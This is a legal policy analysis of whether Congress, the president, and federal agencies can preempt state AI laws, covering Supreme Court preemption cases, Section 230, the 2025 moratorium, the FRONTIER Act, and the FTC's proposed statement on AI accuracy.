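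An AI company might try to extend *Geier* by arguing that the federal government has chosen light regulation and that state lawsuits undermine it. *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002) makes that argument difficult. A boat's propeller killed Jeanne Sprietsma after she fell overboard, and her husband sued, arguing that the motor should have had a propeller guard. The Coast Guard had studied propeller guards and decided in 1990 not to require them. The Court held unanimously that this decision did not block the suit, since declining to impose a national requirement is consistent with leaving the matter to the states. An agency could still preempt state law by formally deciding, within its authority, that nobody should have to install a guard.

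Some justices would narrow obstacle preemption further. In Virginia Uranium v. Warren (2019), Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for himself and two others that "some brooding federal interest" is never enough to preempt a state law and that a company must point to federal law that displaces it. Under that standard, a general federal policy of promoting AI would not preempt state law.

### The 2026 pesticide ruling

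The Court's latest major decision on injury suits favored the manufacturer. John Durnell, who had used the weed killer Roundup for years and developed non-Hodgkin lymphoma, won $1.25 million from a Missouri jury solely on his claim that the label should have warned of cancer. Federal pesticide law bars states from imposing labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had approved the label without a cancer warning.

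On June 25, 2026, the Court ruled 7 to 2 that the federal clause blocked Durnell's claim (Hjelmaas, *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*). Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion treated the EPA's approval as a federal requirement that state law, "including state tort suits," cannot alter (quoted in Faegre Drinker, 2026). The ruling could sharply reduce the manufacturer's liability in tens of thousands of pending cases (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court backs Monsanto in its fight against liability*, 2026).

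Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, joined by Gorsuch. She argued that Missouri's claim paralleled federal law, which forbids selling a pesticide with inadequate warnings and does not treat the EPA's approval as a complete defense. The majority answered that this provision concerns enforcement by the EPA, and that reading it to allow state suits would expose manufacturers to massive liability "for doing what EPA required them to do" (quoted in Greenberg Traurig's *SCOTUS Holds FIFRA Expressly Preempts State Law Failure to Warn Claims*).

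Law firms differ on how far the ruling extends. Dechert expects it to affect over-the-counter drugs, cosmetics and some foods, whose statutes contain similar clauses. *Supreme Court Reinforces EPA's Primary Role in Pesticide Labeling* (2026), from the firm Wiley, describes it as an application of the pesticide law's own clause. On either reading, the ruling applies only where there is an express clause and a federal decision about the product, and general-purpose AI models have neither. If Congress created both, the ruling would be a strong defense for a company whose warnings a federal agency had approved. A claim that the model itself was badly designed might survive, because the Court held in Bates v. Dow Agrosciences (2005) that the pesticide clause covers labels and packaging but not defective design.

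### Federal statutes that may already displace state AI law

Some narrower statutes already limit suits over products that contain AI. In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), on which Kavanaugh relied in the pesticide case, the Court barred most state claims over medical devices that had passed the Food and Drug Administration's full safety review. Most AI devices reach the market by a quicker route, in which the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. The Court held in 1996 that state claims over devices cleared this way can generally proceed.

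Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 could matter much more. It bars anyone from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided, and it overrides inconsistent state law. If one user defames another on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but not Facebook's owner, Meta.

Section 230 already limits state laws on deepfakes. California required large platforms to remove certain election deepfakes within 72 hours of a report. A federal judge struck down that requirement in August 2025 because it conflicted with Section 230, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*. The platforms in that case were hosting what their users had posted. It is harder to say whether Section 230 also protects a company whose own model wrote the text or made the image.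 Swift (2026), in *Outcry over Grok images highlights key US legal question about AI*, notes that the sexual images of minors made with Grok, the model on the social network X, raise this question directly.

The answer depends on who counts as the "information content provider," which the statute defines as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. The argument for protecting AI companies is that a chatbot responds to the user by remixing text that other people wrote, much as a search engine displays extracts from websites, so a company that supplies only a neutral tool should not be liable for the result.

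According to Reason, former Representative Chris Cox, who co-wrote the section, rejects this because the protection does not cover content that a service helped create. The Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* adds that the remix argument should fail when a chatbot invents an accusation. Law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer argue in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026) that the section does not protect AI-generated content. Volokh has pointed out that all human speech also rearranges existing words, and nobody thinks that makes a speaker less responsible for a lie.

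The objectors have the better argument about invented facts. Their argument is harder to apply when a user asks a chatbot to summarize a news article and it accurately repeats the article's false claim, because the falsehood came from someone else, although the model generated the wording.

On the same day in March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg ruled in two cases about Facebook ads that scammers had used to lure people into buying nearly worthless stocks. The scammers pushed up the price, then sold their own shares. In Bouck v. Meta, the investors said Meta's AI tools had written some of the false text and made images for the ads. Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230, reasoning that although the scammers had prompted the language, it was "still the creation of Meta." In Suddeth v. Meta, the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the ads, and he held that Section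 230 protected Meta.

The investors in *Bouck* then lost under a different federal statute, according to *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) on Eric Goldman's blog. That statute, passed in 1998, bars many class actions brought under state law over false statements about traded securities. The investors had argued that Meta helped make the false statements, which brought their case within the statute, and Seeborg dismissed it in June.

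As of August 2026, no court had squarely decided whether the section covers a chatbot's own answers, a question that Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) called "an issue of first impression" that month. Companies have not pushed courts to decide it. Character.AI did not raise the defense in a suit over its chatbot, according to Fortune (2025). Google also did not raise it when seeking to dismiss a suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck, who says Google's AI falsely accused him of sexual assault and other crimes. Google argued instead that he had not adequately alleged damages, publication to other people or the required state of mind, according to the Delaware Superior Court's *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), which let the suit proceed. The companies may doubt that the defense would succeed, but their decisions not to raise it set no precedent.

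A company that raises a Section 230 defense and loses may now have to wait longer to appeal. In *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that Meta could not immediately appeal rulings that denied it Section 230 protection. Masnick and Beadon (2026) object in *Section 230 stories* that the section's main value was ending weak cases early, before the cost of a trial. The ruling gives people suing AI companies more leverage in settlement talks, whether or not Section 230 covers chatbots.

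### What Congress did with earlier technologies

When Congress has displaced state rules on a new technology, it has usually put a federal rule in their place. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) found this pattern across air travel, food labels, car emissions and other fields in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a history published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Congress rarely took over a whole subject, and it acted mainly to keep a national industry from facing conflicting state rules, to stop one state from setting policy for everyone, or to use federal expertise.

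The timing was similar in several cases. Carmakers opposed California's first limits on emissions, then accepted them while arguing that California was a special case. They asked for a national standard only once New York and Pennsylvania were considering their own limits. Congress overrode state emissions rules in 1967 but let California seek permission to keep stricter ones. Food companies lobbied for national nutrition labels when many states were drafting different ones, and Congress let the states enforce the federal rules but not change them. Congress responded faster to Vermont's 2014 law on labeling genetically modified food, replacing it with a much weaker federal standard within a month of its taking effect.

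Fu and Phillips-Robins judged in September 2025 that AI had not reached that point, although they saw a stronger case for federal rules on developing models than on using them. California and New York have since enacted laws that impose duties on the largest developers. The two laws are similar, so they add less pressure for a national rule than conflicting laws would.

That history is about regulation, and Congress has often treated lawsuits separately. Combining it with the court cases gives a varied picture:

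| Product | State regulation | State injury suits |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | Federal law excludes state rules on radiation safety | Survive, even for punitive damages |
| Cars | States may not depart from a federal safety standard on the same subject | Mostly survive, unless they obstruct a federal objective |
| Brand-name prescription drugs | Federal officials approve the drug and its label | Mostly survive if the maker could have strengthened the warning |
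| Pesticides | States may restrict sale and use but may not add to the label | Fail if they demand a warning that the EPA found unnecessary |
| Guns | States may regulate sales, within the Second Amendment | Mostly barred since 2005 |

Congress treated guns in nearly the opposite way from nuclear power, leaving most regulation to the states and barring most suits against the industry. Section 230 similarly removed state liability for what platforms publish without setting a federal standard of care. A federal law shielding AI developers from liability for their customers' crimes, as the White House has proposed, would follow those two precedents more closely than the regulatory precedents in the Carnegie history.

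## Whether Congress can override state AI laws

Selling AI is interstate commerce, so Congress can override most state laws that bind AI companies. The Constitution's anti-commandeering rule limits how it can do this. Congress may set rules for people and firms, or give them rights that override a state's rules, but it may not order a state to pass, keep or refrain from passing a law. The rule is unlikely to stop Congress from replacing state AI laws with federal ones. Lawyers disagree about whether Congress could suspend state AI laws without replacing them, as the House of Representatives voted to do in 2025.

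### The rule against commanding the states

*New York v. United States* (1992) concerned low-level radioactive waste from places such as hospitals and power plants. Only three states had disposal sites, and they no longer wanted to accept other states' waste. In 1985 Congress passed a law pressing the other states to arrange their own disposal. A state that had not done so by 1996 would have to take over its producers' waste or become liable for their losses.

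The Supreme Court struck down that provision by 6 to 3. Justice O'Connor wrote that it made states choose between regulating as Congress instructed and taking the waste, and that Congress had no power to order either. She was concerned that if Congress makes a state decide where to bury radioactive waste, residents will blame state officials instead of the members of Congress who forced the decision.

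*Printz v. United States* (1997) extended the rule to state and local officers. Congress had required local police chiefs and sheriffs to check the backgrounds of handgun buyers until a national system was ready. Sheriffs from Montana and Arizona sued, and the Court ruled for them 5 to 4.

The rule reached its present form in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018). A 1992 federal law barred most states from authorizing sports betting. New Jersey's voters approved sports betting in 2011, and the state legalized it at casinos and racetracks. The sports leagues sued and won, so in 2014 the state repealed some of its bans on sports betting. The leagues sued again, arguing that *New York* and *Printz* concerned orders to act, while this law only prohibited action. Justice Alito called that distinction "empty," and seven justices agreed that the law was unconstitutional.

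Alito reasoned that a preemption clause is valid, whatever its wording, if in substance it restricts private parties or gives them rights. The 1978 airline clause passes that test, although it is worded as a command that a state "may not enact or enforce a law" on an airline's prices, routes or services. The betting law's ban on state authorization fails the test because it neither gave anyone a right to take bets nor restricted private parties.

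For example, Congress can make it a federal crime to publish a sexual deepfake, and has done so, but it could not order Ohio to pass its own ban or forbid Ohio to repeal one.

### The moratorium that the House passed in 2025

On May 22, 2025, the House passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The moratorium would have barred states from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems that had entered interstate commerce. According to *House Moratorium on State AI Laws is Over-Broad, Unproductive, and Likely Unconstitutional* (Goodman, 2025), the bill defined automated decision systems so broadly that the term might have covered a city's data-based rules for deciding which buildings to inspect first.

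The Senate turned the moratorium into a condition on federal broadband money. That largely avoids the commandeering problem, because a state can refuse the money, but it raises the question of how much funding Congress may threaten to withhold. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, judged that one version probably put the whole $42.5 billion program at risk, not only the $500 million the bill would add.

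Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, cosponsored a compromise that cut the period to five years, but then turned against it, saying that Congress should not block the states until it passed its own laws on children's online safety and privacy. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. State lawmakers and attorneys general of both parties had opposed it, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. The White House then tried and failed to put the ban into a defense bill, according to Trahan (2026) in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*.

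### Suspending state law without a federal replacement

Just Security's *AI Governance Needs Federalism, Not a Federally Imposed Moratorium* (2025) makes the main constitutional case against the House text, arguing that the moratorium did not regulate private conduct and that there was no federal AI framework for it to protect. On this view, the Court could read the airline clause as a grant of rights because Congress had a comprehensive scheme for the airline industry. Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, similarly thinks the moratorium was not really preemption, because Congress had passed no substantive AI law for the states to conflict with.

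In *Moratoria After Murphy*, Riggs argues that broad preemption without a federal standard is constitutional, though a bad idea. He reads a moratorium as giving people and companies a right not to be subject to a certain kind of state law, as the airline clause does. He notes that the Supreme Court has never struck down an express preemption clause because too little federal regulation came with it. He also argues that if Congress repealed the duties in a valid statute but kept its preemption clause, the clause would not become an order to the states.

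Riggs has the better argument about state laws that restrict companies. The betting law in *Murphy* kept state prohibitions in force, so would-be bookmakers had less freedom than their state wanted to give them. A moratorium would instead remove state restrictions, giving AI companies more freedom than their states want them to have. The House text also exempted state laws meant mainly to remove legal obstacles to AI.

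Section 230 and the 2005 Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act also displaced state liability without setting a federal standard in its place. The gun law survived a commandeering challenge in Pennsylvania.

Just Security objects that the federal right must be more than a by-product of a ban on state action, because otherwise any order to a state could count as giving somebody a right. But the betting law could not have counted, since it gave nobody outside government any freedom. The objection is stronger as a point about drafting, because Section 230 and the gun law identify the companies they protect and the suits they block, whereas the House text mentioned only what states may not do.

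The closest precedent for a moratorium is the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which barred states for three years from imposing new taxes on internet access and from singling out online sales for tax. Congress later made the ban permanent. Goodman points out that the act was much narrower than the AI moratorium and that some scholars doubt it would survive *Murphy*, a question the Supreme Court has not decided.

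Riggs also relies on the dormant Commerce Clause. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), the Court struck down an Illinois law requiring curved mudflaps on trucks, because nearly every other state allowed straight ones and Arkansas required them. The truckers escaped the Illinois law although Congress had not acted. Riggs infers that Congress can surely do by statute what the Commerce Clause does by itself, and so can void some state laws without regulating.

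The mudflap case shows that a state law can fall without a federal rule to replace it. It does not justify a moratorium on every AI law, because the Court struck down one statute after finding that it burdened interstate commerce too heavily. The House text would have suspended dozens of laws with no such finding. To suspend those laws, Congress would have to rely on its own commerce power, and courts defer to its judgment about what affects commerce. But the mudflap case did not involve commandeering. A court that strikes down a state law is applying the Constitution, which binds the states directly. Congress has to act through private parties, so the argument still depends on reading the moratorium as giving those parties a right.

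Another objection is that a moratorium might not create a uniform right. Riggs imagines that California bans students from using AI to write essays, Congress then bars new state AI laws, and Montana later passes the same ban. Students could then use AI for their essays in Montana but not in California, so it is hard to name anything that federal law entitles students in both states to do. He answers that preemption clauses often work this way. An airline has a right to be free of state laws about fares, but it has no general right to set any fare it likes, because it must still obey state laws on contracts and discrimination.

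That answer is persuasive, although the airlines at least have the same immunity in every state. The Constitution requires federal excise taxes and bankruptcy laws to be uniform, but not commerce regulations. The House text did not raise the problem, since it would have stopped enforcement of both existing and new laws. A freeze on new laws alone would be a stranger policy, because it would preserve the patchwork of state laws that its supporters want to end.

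The moratorium was most vulnerable where a state regulates its own agencies. Goodman cites a Texas bill that would require state agencies to tell Texans when they are dealing with an AI system. If Congress forbade Texas to enforce that rule, it would interfere in how the state runs its agencies, and it is hard to see which private party would gain a right. Companies that sell software to the agencies might claim one, but the rule would not require them to disclose anything.

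Goodman also doubts that the commerce power covers AI that stays within a state, such as software that a Tennessee company makes for Tennessee schools. This argument is weaker because the House text applied only to systems that had entered interstate commerce, and selling software is economic activity that Congress can probably reach under *Raich* even within one state.

Both sides would accept much the same statute if Congress drafted it differently. Just Security concedes that Congress may regulate private parties by giving them an explicit right to engage in an activity. Riggs suggests a law making everyone immune from civil liability under state AI laws passed after a certain date. Such a law would probably survive a commandeering challenge, although it would still need to exempt state agencies' own rules. The anti-commandeering rule would then do little to protect state AI laws if Congress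 wanted to suspend them. In 2025, the Senate vote protected them more effectively.

### The 2026 bills

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would require developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside audits. In return, it would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would leave state laws on use and deployment in place.

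The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes this as turning the best state rules into national ones. Critics replied that the states would lose the power to go further. More than 200 state legislators from both parties asked Congress to remove the preemption clause, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favors AI regulation, said the draft would turn the current floor into "a federal ceiling." The Institute for Law & AI opposed passing the draft as written but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption would be "an excellent first step."

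The sponsors narrowed the June draft's preemption clause. On July 23, three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the new bill, Capitol Releases reports. But the new preemption clause has no expiration date, and Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that it would restrict the states permanently. The states could regulate more subjects than under the June draft but could not expect to regain authority over the rest after three years.

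The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In October, a House Democrat published draft legislation to make it easier to sue AI developers, and the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a plan for catastrophic risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

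Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November. On December 1, Trahan wrote that safety and transparency duties like those in the FRONTIER Act once seemed the most she could hope for but were now "table stakes." She is updating the bill to put independent evaluators inside the largest AI companies, require reports of near misses, and let the government order specific fixes or pause a model.

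### What section 9 of the FRONTIER Act bars

Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" for AI developers in the bill's three areas: risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident involving a model trained with a very large amount of computing power.

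The states would keep their authority over:

- laws that apply generally and do not target AI developers;
- the use of AI by deployers and users, as long as the law puts no substantive duty on developers over how they build, test or release models;
- the protection of minors from harm caused by AI, including rules on age verification and sexual content;
- the state government's own purchase and use of AI.

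The last exception removes the problem with the Texas agencies. The rest of section 9 should also satisfy the anti-commandeering rule, because the same bill puts federal duties on developers. The wording "adopt or enforce" also resembles the airline clause. State attorneys general could choose whether to help enforce the federal duties, so the bill avoids the conscription that the Court rejected in *Printz*.

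The word "new" may cause more trouble. The sponsors' explanation, Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws section 9 targets. All three existed before the bill could take effect, so California could argue that its obligations are not new. A developer would answer that "new" means additional to federal obligations, and that a ban on *enforcing* laws must cover some that already exist. The developer's reading fits the sponsors' purpose better, but Congress could settle this by naming the three laws in the text. SB 53's protection for employees who report dangers would probably survive on either reading, because it falls outside the three areas.

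Incident reporting is broader than the other two areas. The bill's definition covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and is not clearly limited to catastrophic harm. Suppose a state required sellers of therapy chatbots to report suicides among adult users. A company could argue that section 9 blocks the rule, although the federal bill would not require it to report those deaths. The state would answer that the heading refers to "frontier AI," meaning the most advanced models, and that Congress was not thinking of therapy apps.

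Section 9 would also displace some state duties without replacing them. Under the federal bill, only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verifier. States could not require a smaller company to hire one, even if it trained an equally powerful model. For smaller companies, this part of section 9 would work much like a moratorium, although they would still have other federal duties.

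Much of this would change if Congress chose floor preemption, which lets states add stricter rules but not go below a federal minimum. Illinois requires annual independent audits of the leading AI companies. A floor would let it later require them twice a year, which section 9 would not allow. Just Security recommends a version of this, with federal baseline standards and room for states to experiment within them. Companies could still face different rules in different states, however, which is the main complaint that preemption is supposed to address.

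### The line between development and use

Both the June draft and the FRONTIER Act distinguish between developing AI, which the federal government would largely oversee, and using it, which the states would continue to regulate. The sponsors justify federal rules on the ground that AI risks "don't stop at state lines," as they wrote in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. That resembles the distinction in *Morrison* between national commerce and local violence, but the two lines fall in different places:

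| Conduct | Does the commerce power reach it? | Would section 9 bar state law on it? |
|---|---|---|
| A company trains and sells a very powerful model | Yes | Yes, in the three areas |
| An employer ranks job applicants with AI | Yes | No |
| A man posts a sexual deepfake of a coworker | Yes, through his use of the internet | No |
| A hobbyist trains a small model for herself | Probably, under *Raich* | Almost never |
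| A man assaults a neighbor after planning it with a chatbot | Not the assault itself | No |

In *Morrison* the Court asked whether the conduct was economic, while Section 9 depends on who has the duty and what kind of duty it is. Most uses of AI at work are economic, so Congress could override state rules on hiring software. The bill would leave those rules in place as a matter of policy, which a later Congress could change. The Constitution itself would leave only the assault to the states.

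The bill follows *Morrison* in how it treats violence. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model acting on its own in ways that would be murder or assault if a person did them. But Congress would be regulating the company that makes the model, which is plainly commerce, rather than punishing those acts.

Development and use are harder to separate when one company does both, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Section 9 exempts only an entity that is "solely a deployer," so OpenAI would count as a developer even when a state was regulating how it runs the service. A hospital that further trained an open-weight model on its own records might count as a developer too. Both would still be subject to state laws outside the three areas section 9 covers, but a state could no longer assume that a rule written for users was safe from preemption.

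The June draft would have caused more of these disputes because it covered development in general. Suppose a state let employers use hiring software only if its maker had tested it for bias. The employer would have the legal duty, but the maker would have to do the testing. Under the June draft, the maker could have argued that this law regulated development. Under section 9, the law would probably survive because bias in hiring is not a catastrophic risk.

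A state might use the same technique on the subjects that section 9 does cover, by forbidding hospitals to use any powerful model without an independent audit of its maker's safety plan. Formally, the rule would bind only the hospitals. The Supreme Court rejected a similar approach in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). Federal law prevented California from telling slaughterhouses how to handle pigs that could not walk, so the state also banned the sale of the meat. The Court unanimously held that federal law preempted the sales ban too, because the ban was a way of regulating the slaughterhouses. The hospital rule would probably fail for the same reason.

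Section 9 preserves rules on what state governments buy. California could therefore refuse to buy AI for its agencies from any company that had not passed a safety audit, even if it could no longer require the audit by law.

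## Whether the president and agencies can override state AI laws without a statute

Congress has not passed a general law overriding state AI laws, so the Trump administration has tried to restrain them with powers that the president and federal agencies already have. President Trump gave the main instructions in Executive Order 14365 of December 11, 2025, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He complained of "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" and ordered four parts of the government to act:

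- The Justice Department had to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had to list "onerous" state AI laws and deny some broadband money to the states that have them.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, had to explain when that law preempts state AI laws.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and broadcast services, had to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.

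### Why the order does not preempt state law

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the officials who work for him. State legislators and attorneys general do not work for him, so he can bind them only if the Constitution or an act of Congress gives him that authority. The Supreme Court enforced this limit in 1952, when it ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War.

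Medellín v. Texas (2008) is closer to the AI dispute, because a president was trying to override state law. Texas had sentenced José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, to death for murder, and the police had never told him that a treaty let him contact his consulate. An international court ruled that the United States had to review cases like his, and President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. Texas refused because Medellín had raised the issue too late under its own rules. The Supreme Court sided with Texas, holding that Congress had not made the international ruling binding in state courts and that Bush could not do so by memorandum.

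Presidents have more power to override state laws when foreign affairs are involved. In American Insurance Association v. Garamendi (2003), the Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose their Holocaust-era policies, because it interfered with agreements the president had reached with European governments. Trump's order cites no agreement with another country that state rules on hiring software would disrupt. It mentions "a race with adversaries for supremacy" in AI, but a general wish to stay ahead is a much weaker ground for preemption.

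Trump did not claim that the order displaces state AI laws. He told officials to carry it out "consistent with applicable law," and state AI laws remain enforceable unless a court or Congress acts, as ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) advised companies. An employer that violated Illinois's rules on AI in hiring could not use the order as a defense.

The administration argues that some state AI laws are already invalid because they burden interstate commerce too heavily, conflict with existing federal statutes, or violate the First Amendment by forcing companies to publish certain information. Courts can strike down such laws without a new act of Congress, though the administration must prove the violation for each law. Trump told the Task Force to challenge laws "inconsistent with the policy" of minimal regulation, but a judge cannot strike down a state law merely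 because it is inconsistent with a president's policy.

### The AI Litigation Task Force

The Task Force needs little new authority, because the Justice Department already sues states. In Arizona v. United States (2012), the department persuaded the Supreme Court to strike down most of the disputed parts of an Arizona immigration law. But it relied on detailed federal immigration statutes in that case, and Congress has passed nothing comparable on AI.

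The department can avoid that difficulty by arguing that a state law violates the Constitution directly. Companies usually bring such cases, since they bear the cost of the law, and the department can ask to join them. The Justice Department created the Task Force in January 2026, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* reports that on April 24 the department moved to join a suit that Elon Musk's company xAI had brought against Colorado. In June, ABC News reported that there was no indication the White House had gone to court against a state's AI law. Both reports can be true if the administration had joined a company's case but not started its own.

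### The list of onerous laws and the FCC

The Commerce Department can review state laws and list them without special permission from Congress, because the list isn't binding. Trump required the list to include, at a minimum, laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that compel disclosures in violation of the Constitution. Other parts of the order depend on the list, which would identify targets for the Task Force and the states that could lose broadband money. The FCC would have 90 days after the list is published to start its proceeding.

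Commerce had until March 11, 2026 to publish the list and does not appear to have done so by early December. If it has not, the FCC's deadline has not started to run.

The FCC would also need authority from Congress, which it probably lacks. In Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC (1986), the Supreme Court held that the agency could not override state rules on how telephone companies depreciate equipment when setting local rates, because Congress had not given it that power. After the FCC gave up most of its authority over broadband providers, a federal appeals court ruled in 2019 that the agency could not impose a blanket ban on state regulation of them.

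Congress gave the FCC power over communication by wire and radio. An AI model's safety report is not such communication, even if customers reach the model over the internet. Before Trump signed the order, TechFreedom (2025), a technology policy group that wants Congress to preempt some state AI laws, argued that courts would reject FCC preemption of AI laws that don't directly affect communications networks. The FCC would have a better case for preempting a state rule on how a telephone company uses AI to route calls.

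### The FTC's proposed statement

The FTC has gone furthest in arguing that an existing statute preempts state AI laws. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive" business conduct. On July 1, 2026, more than three months after Trump's deadline, the commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a statement applying that ban to AI. Its argument has four steps:

- AI companies have led customers to expect that their systems try to give the best answers they can.
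- A company deceives those customers if it secretly steers its system toward another goal, such as an ideological one.
- A company that does this to comply with a state law has no defense under Section 5.
- A state law that requires the deception conflicts with Section 5, which therefore preempts it.

The FTC does not treat ordinary AI mistakes as deception, because they come from technical limits rather than a hidden goal. Its main example of a state law that causes deception is Colorado's. The 2024 version required care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and the FTC thinks the version that replaced it in May 2026 could still make developers liable for discrimination by their customers. The FTC (2026) wrote that federal law "impliedly" preempts such a law to the extent that the two conflict.

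Suppose a bank buys software that predicts which applicants will repay a loan. The developer, fearing liability in Colorado, adjusts the software to narrow the gap in approvals between Black and white applicants but still advertises it as the most accurate prediction available. The FTC could call that deceptive. The developer could avoid the problem by telling the bank about the adjustment. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC accepts that truthful disclosure can prevent liability, although a notice buried in the terms of service may not be enough.

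That concession weakens the preemption claim. If the developer can adjust the software and disclose the adjustment, it can obey both Colorado law and the FTC. Unlike the generic drug makers in *PLIVA*, it can change what it tells customers.

The FTC could instead argue that Colorado's law is an obstacle to Section 5, even though a company can obey both. Arnold & Porter suggest that state law may create such an obstacle by pushing developers to alter outputs in ways that are hard to disclose fully. This is the better version of the argument, but it depends on predicting how companies will respond to Colorado's law, which does not require them to hide anything.

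The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, made the broadest objections. *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center to the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) argues that reasonable consumers expect companies to obey the law, including state civil rights law, so compliance cannot mislead them. It also argues that discrimination by biased software is probably an unfair practice under the FTC's own Section 5 test, because the software can deprive people of jobs or homes, they usually cannot choose which software screens them, and no benefit outweighs the harm. The FTC had acted against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over facial recognition that harmed Black, Asian, Latino and women shoppers in particular.

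EPIC's claim about consumer expectations goes a little too far. A bank that buys software advertised as the most accurate available may want to know that the developer traded some accuracy for another goal, even a lawful one. But that is a reason to require the developer to disclose the tradeoff, not to invalidate the state law that led to it.

Attorneys general from 20 states and the District of Columbia challenged the FTC's idea of accuracy in a letter from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026). They note that developers shape every model through their choice of training data and later adjustments. Many developers also train their models to refuse to help with weapons of mass destruction, and the attorneys general do not think this makes a model less accurate. They also rely on the FTC's concession that the FTC Act does not expressly preempt state law. They add that Congress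 knows how to write an express preemption clause, because it put one in the law on cigarette advertising.

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research group, largely agrees with the administration about policy but not about preemption. It favors uniform federal rules and shares the FTC's worry about excessive state regulation, but it knows of no state AI law that makes it impossible to comply with both the state law and the FTC Act. State consumer protection laws have long operated alongside the FTC Act, and many copy its wording. ICLE also doubts that the companies made the promise the FTC relies on, since they warn users about errors. OpenAI, for example, tells users that accuracy "will never reach 100%."

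In 1989 the FTC issued a rule overriding state limits on how optometrists could run their businesses. A federal appeals court struck it down the next year because Congress had not clearly authorized the commission to regulate states acting as governments. The FTC's AI policy statement may avoid that problem because it is aimed at companies, but it has less legal force than a rule. In it, the FTC explains how it reads the law and plans to enforce it. A judge would interpret the statute independently, as the Supreme Court has required since Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo (2024).

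The statement could affect companies even without a court ruling. A developer that follows Colorado's law might face an expensive federal investigation, and EPIC believes the FTC is using that threat to discourage compliance. The Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal at the end of August, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December.

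### Conditions on broadband money

Only Congress has the power to spend federal money, and an agency can attach conditions to a grant only if Congress has authorized them. In 2018 the Ninth Circuit held that Trump could not use an executive order to withhold grants from cities that refused to help with immigration enforcement, because Congress had not made that help a condition of the grants.

Even Congress has to respect limits, most of which the Supreme Court set out in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). Congress had directed the transportation secretary to withhold a small share of highway money from states where people under 21 could buy alcohol, and South Dakota allowed 19-year-olds to buy weak beer. The Court upheld the condition by 7 to 2. Its test has five parts:

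- The spending must serve the general welfare, a question on which courts defer heavily to Congress.
- Congress must state the condition clearly, so that a state knows what it is accepting.
- The condition must relate to the purpose of the federal program.
- It must not lead the state to violate the Constitution.
- The financial pressure must not amount to compulsion.

The Court first found a federal funding condition coercive in NFIB v. Sebelius, the 2012 health insurance case, in which seven justices objected to the threat to withhold states' Medicaid money. Chief Justice Roberts also wrote that Congress may not surprise states with new conditions after they have joined a program.

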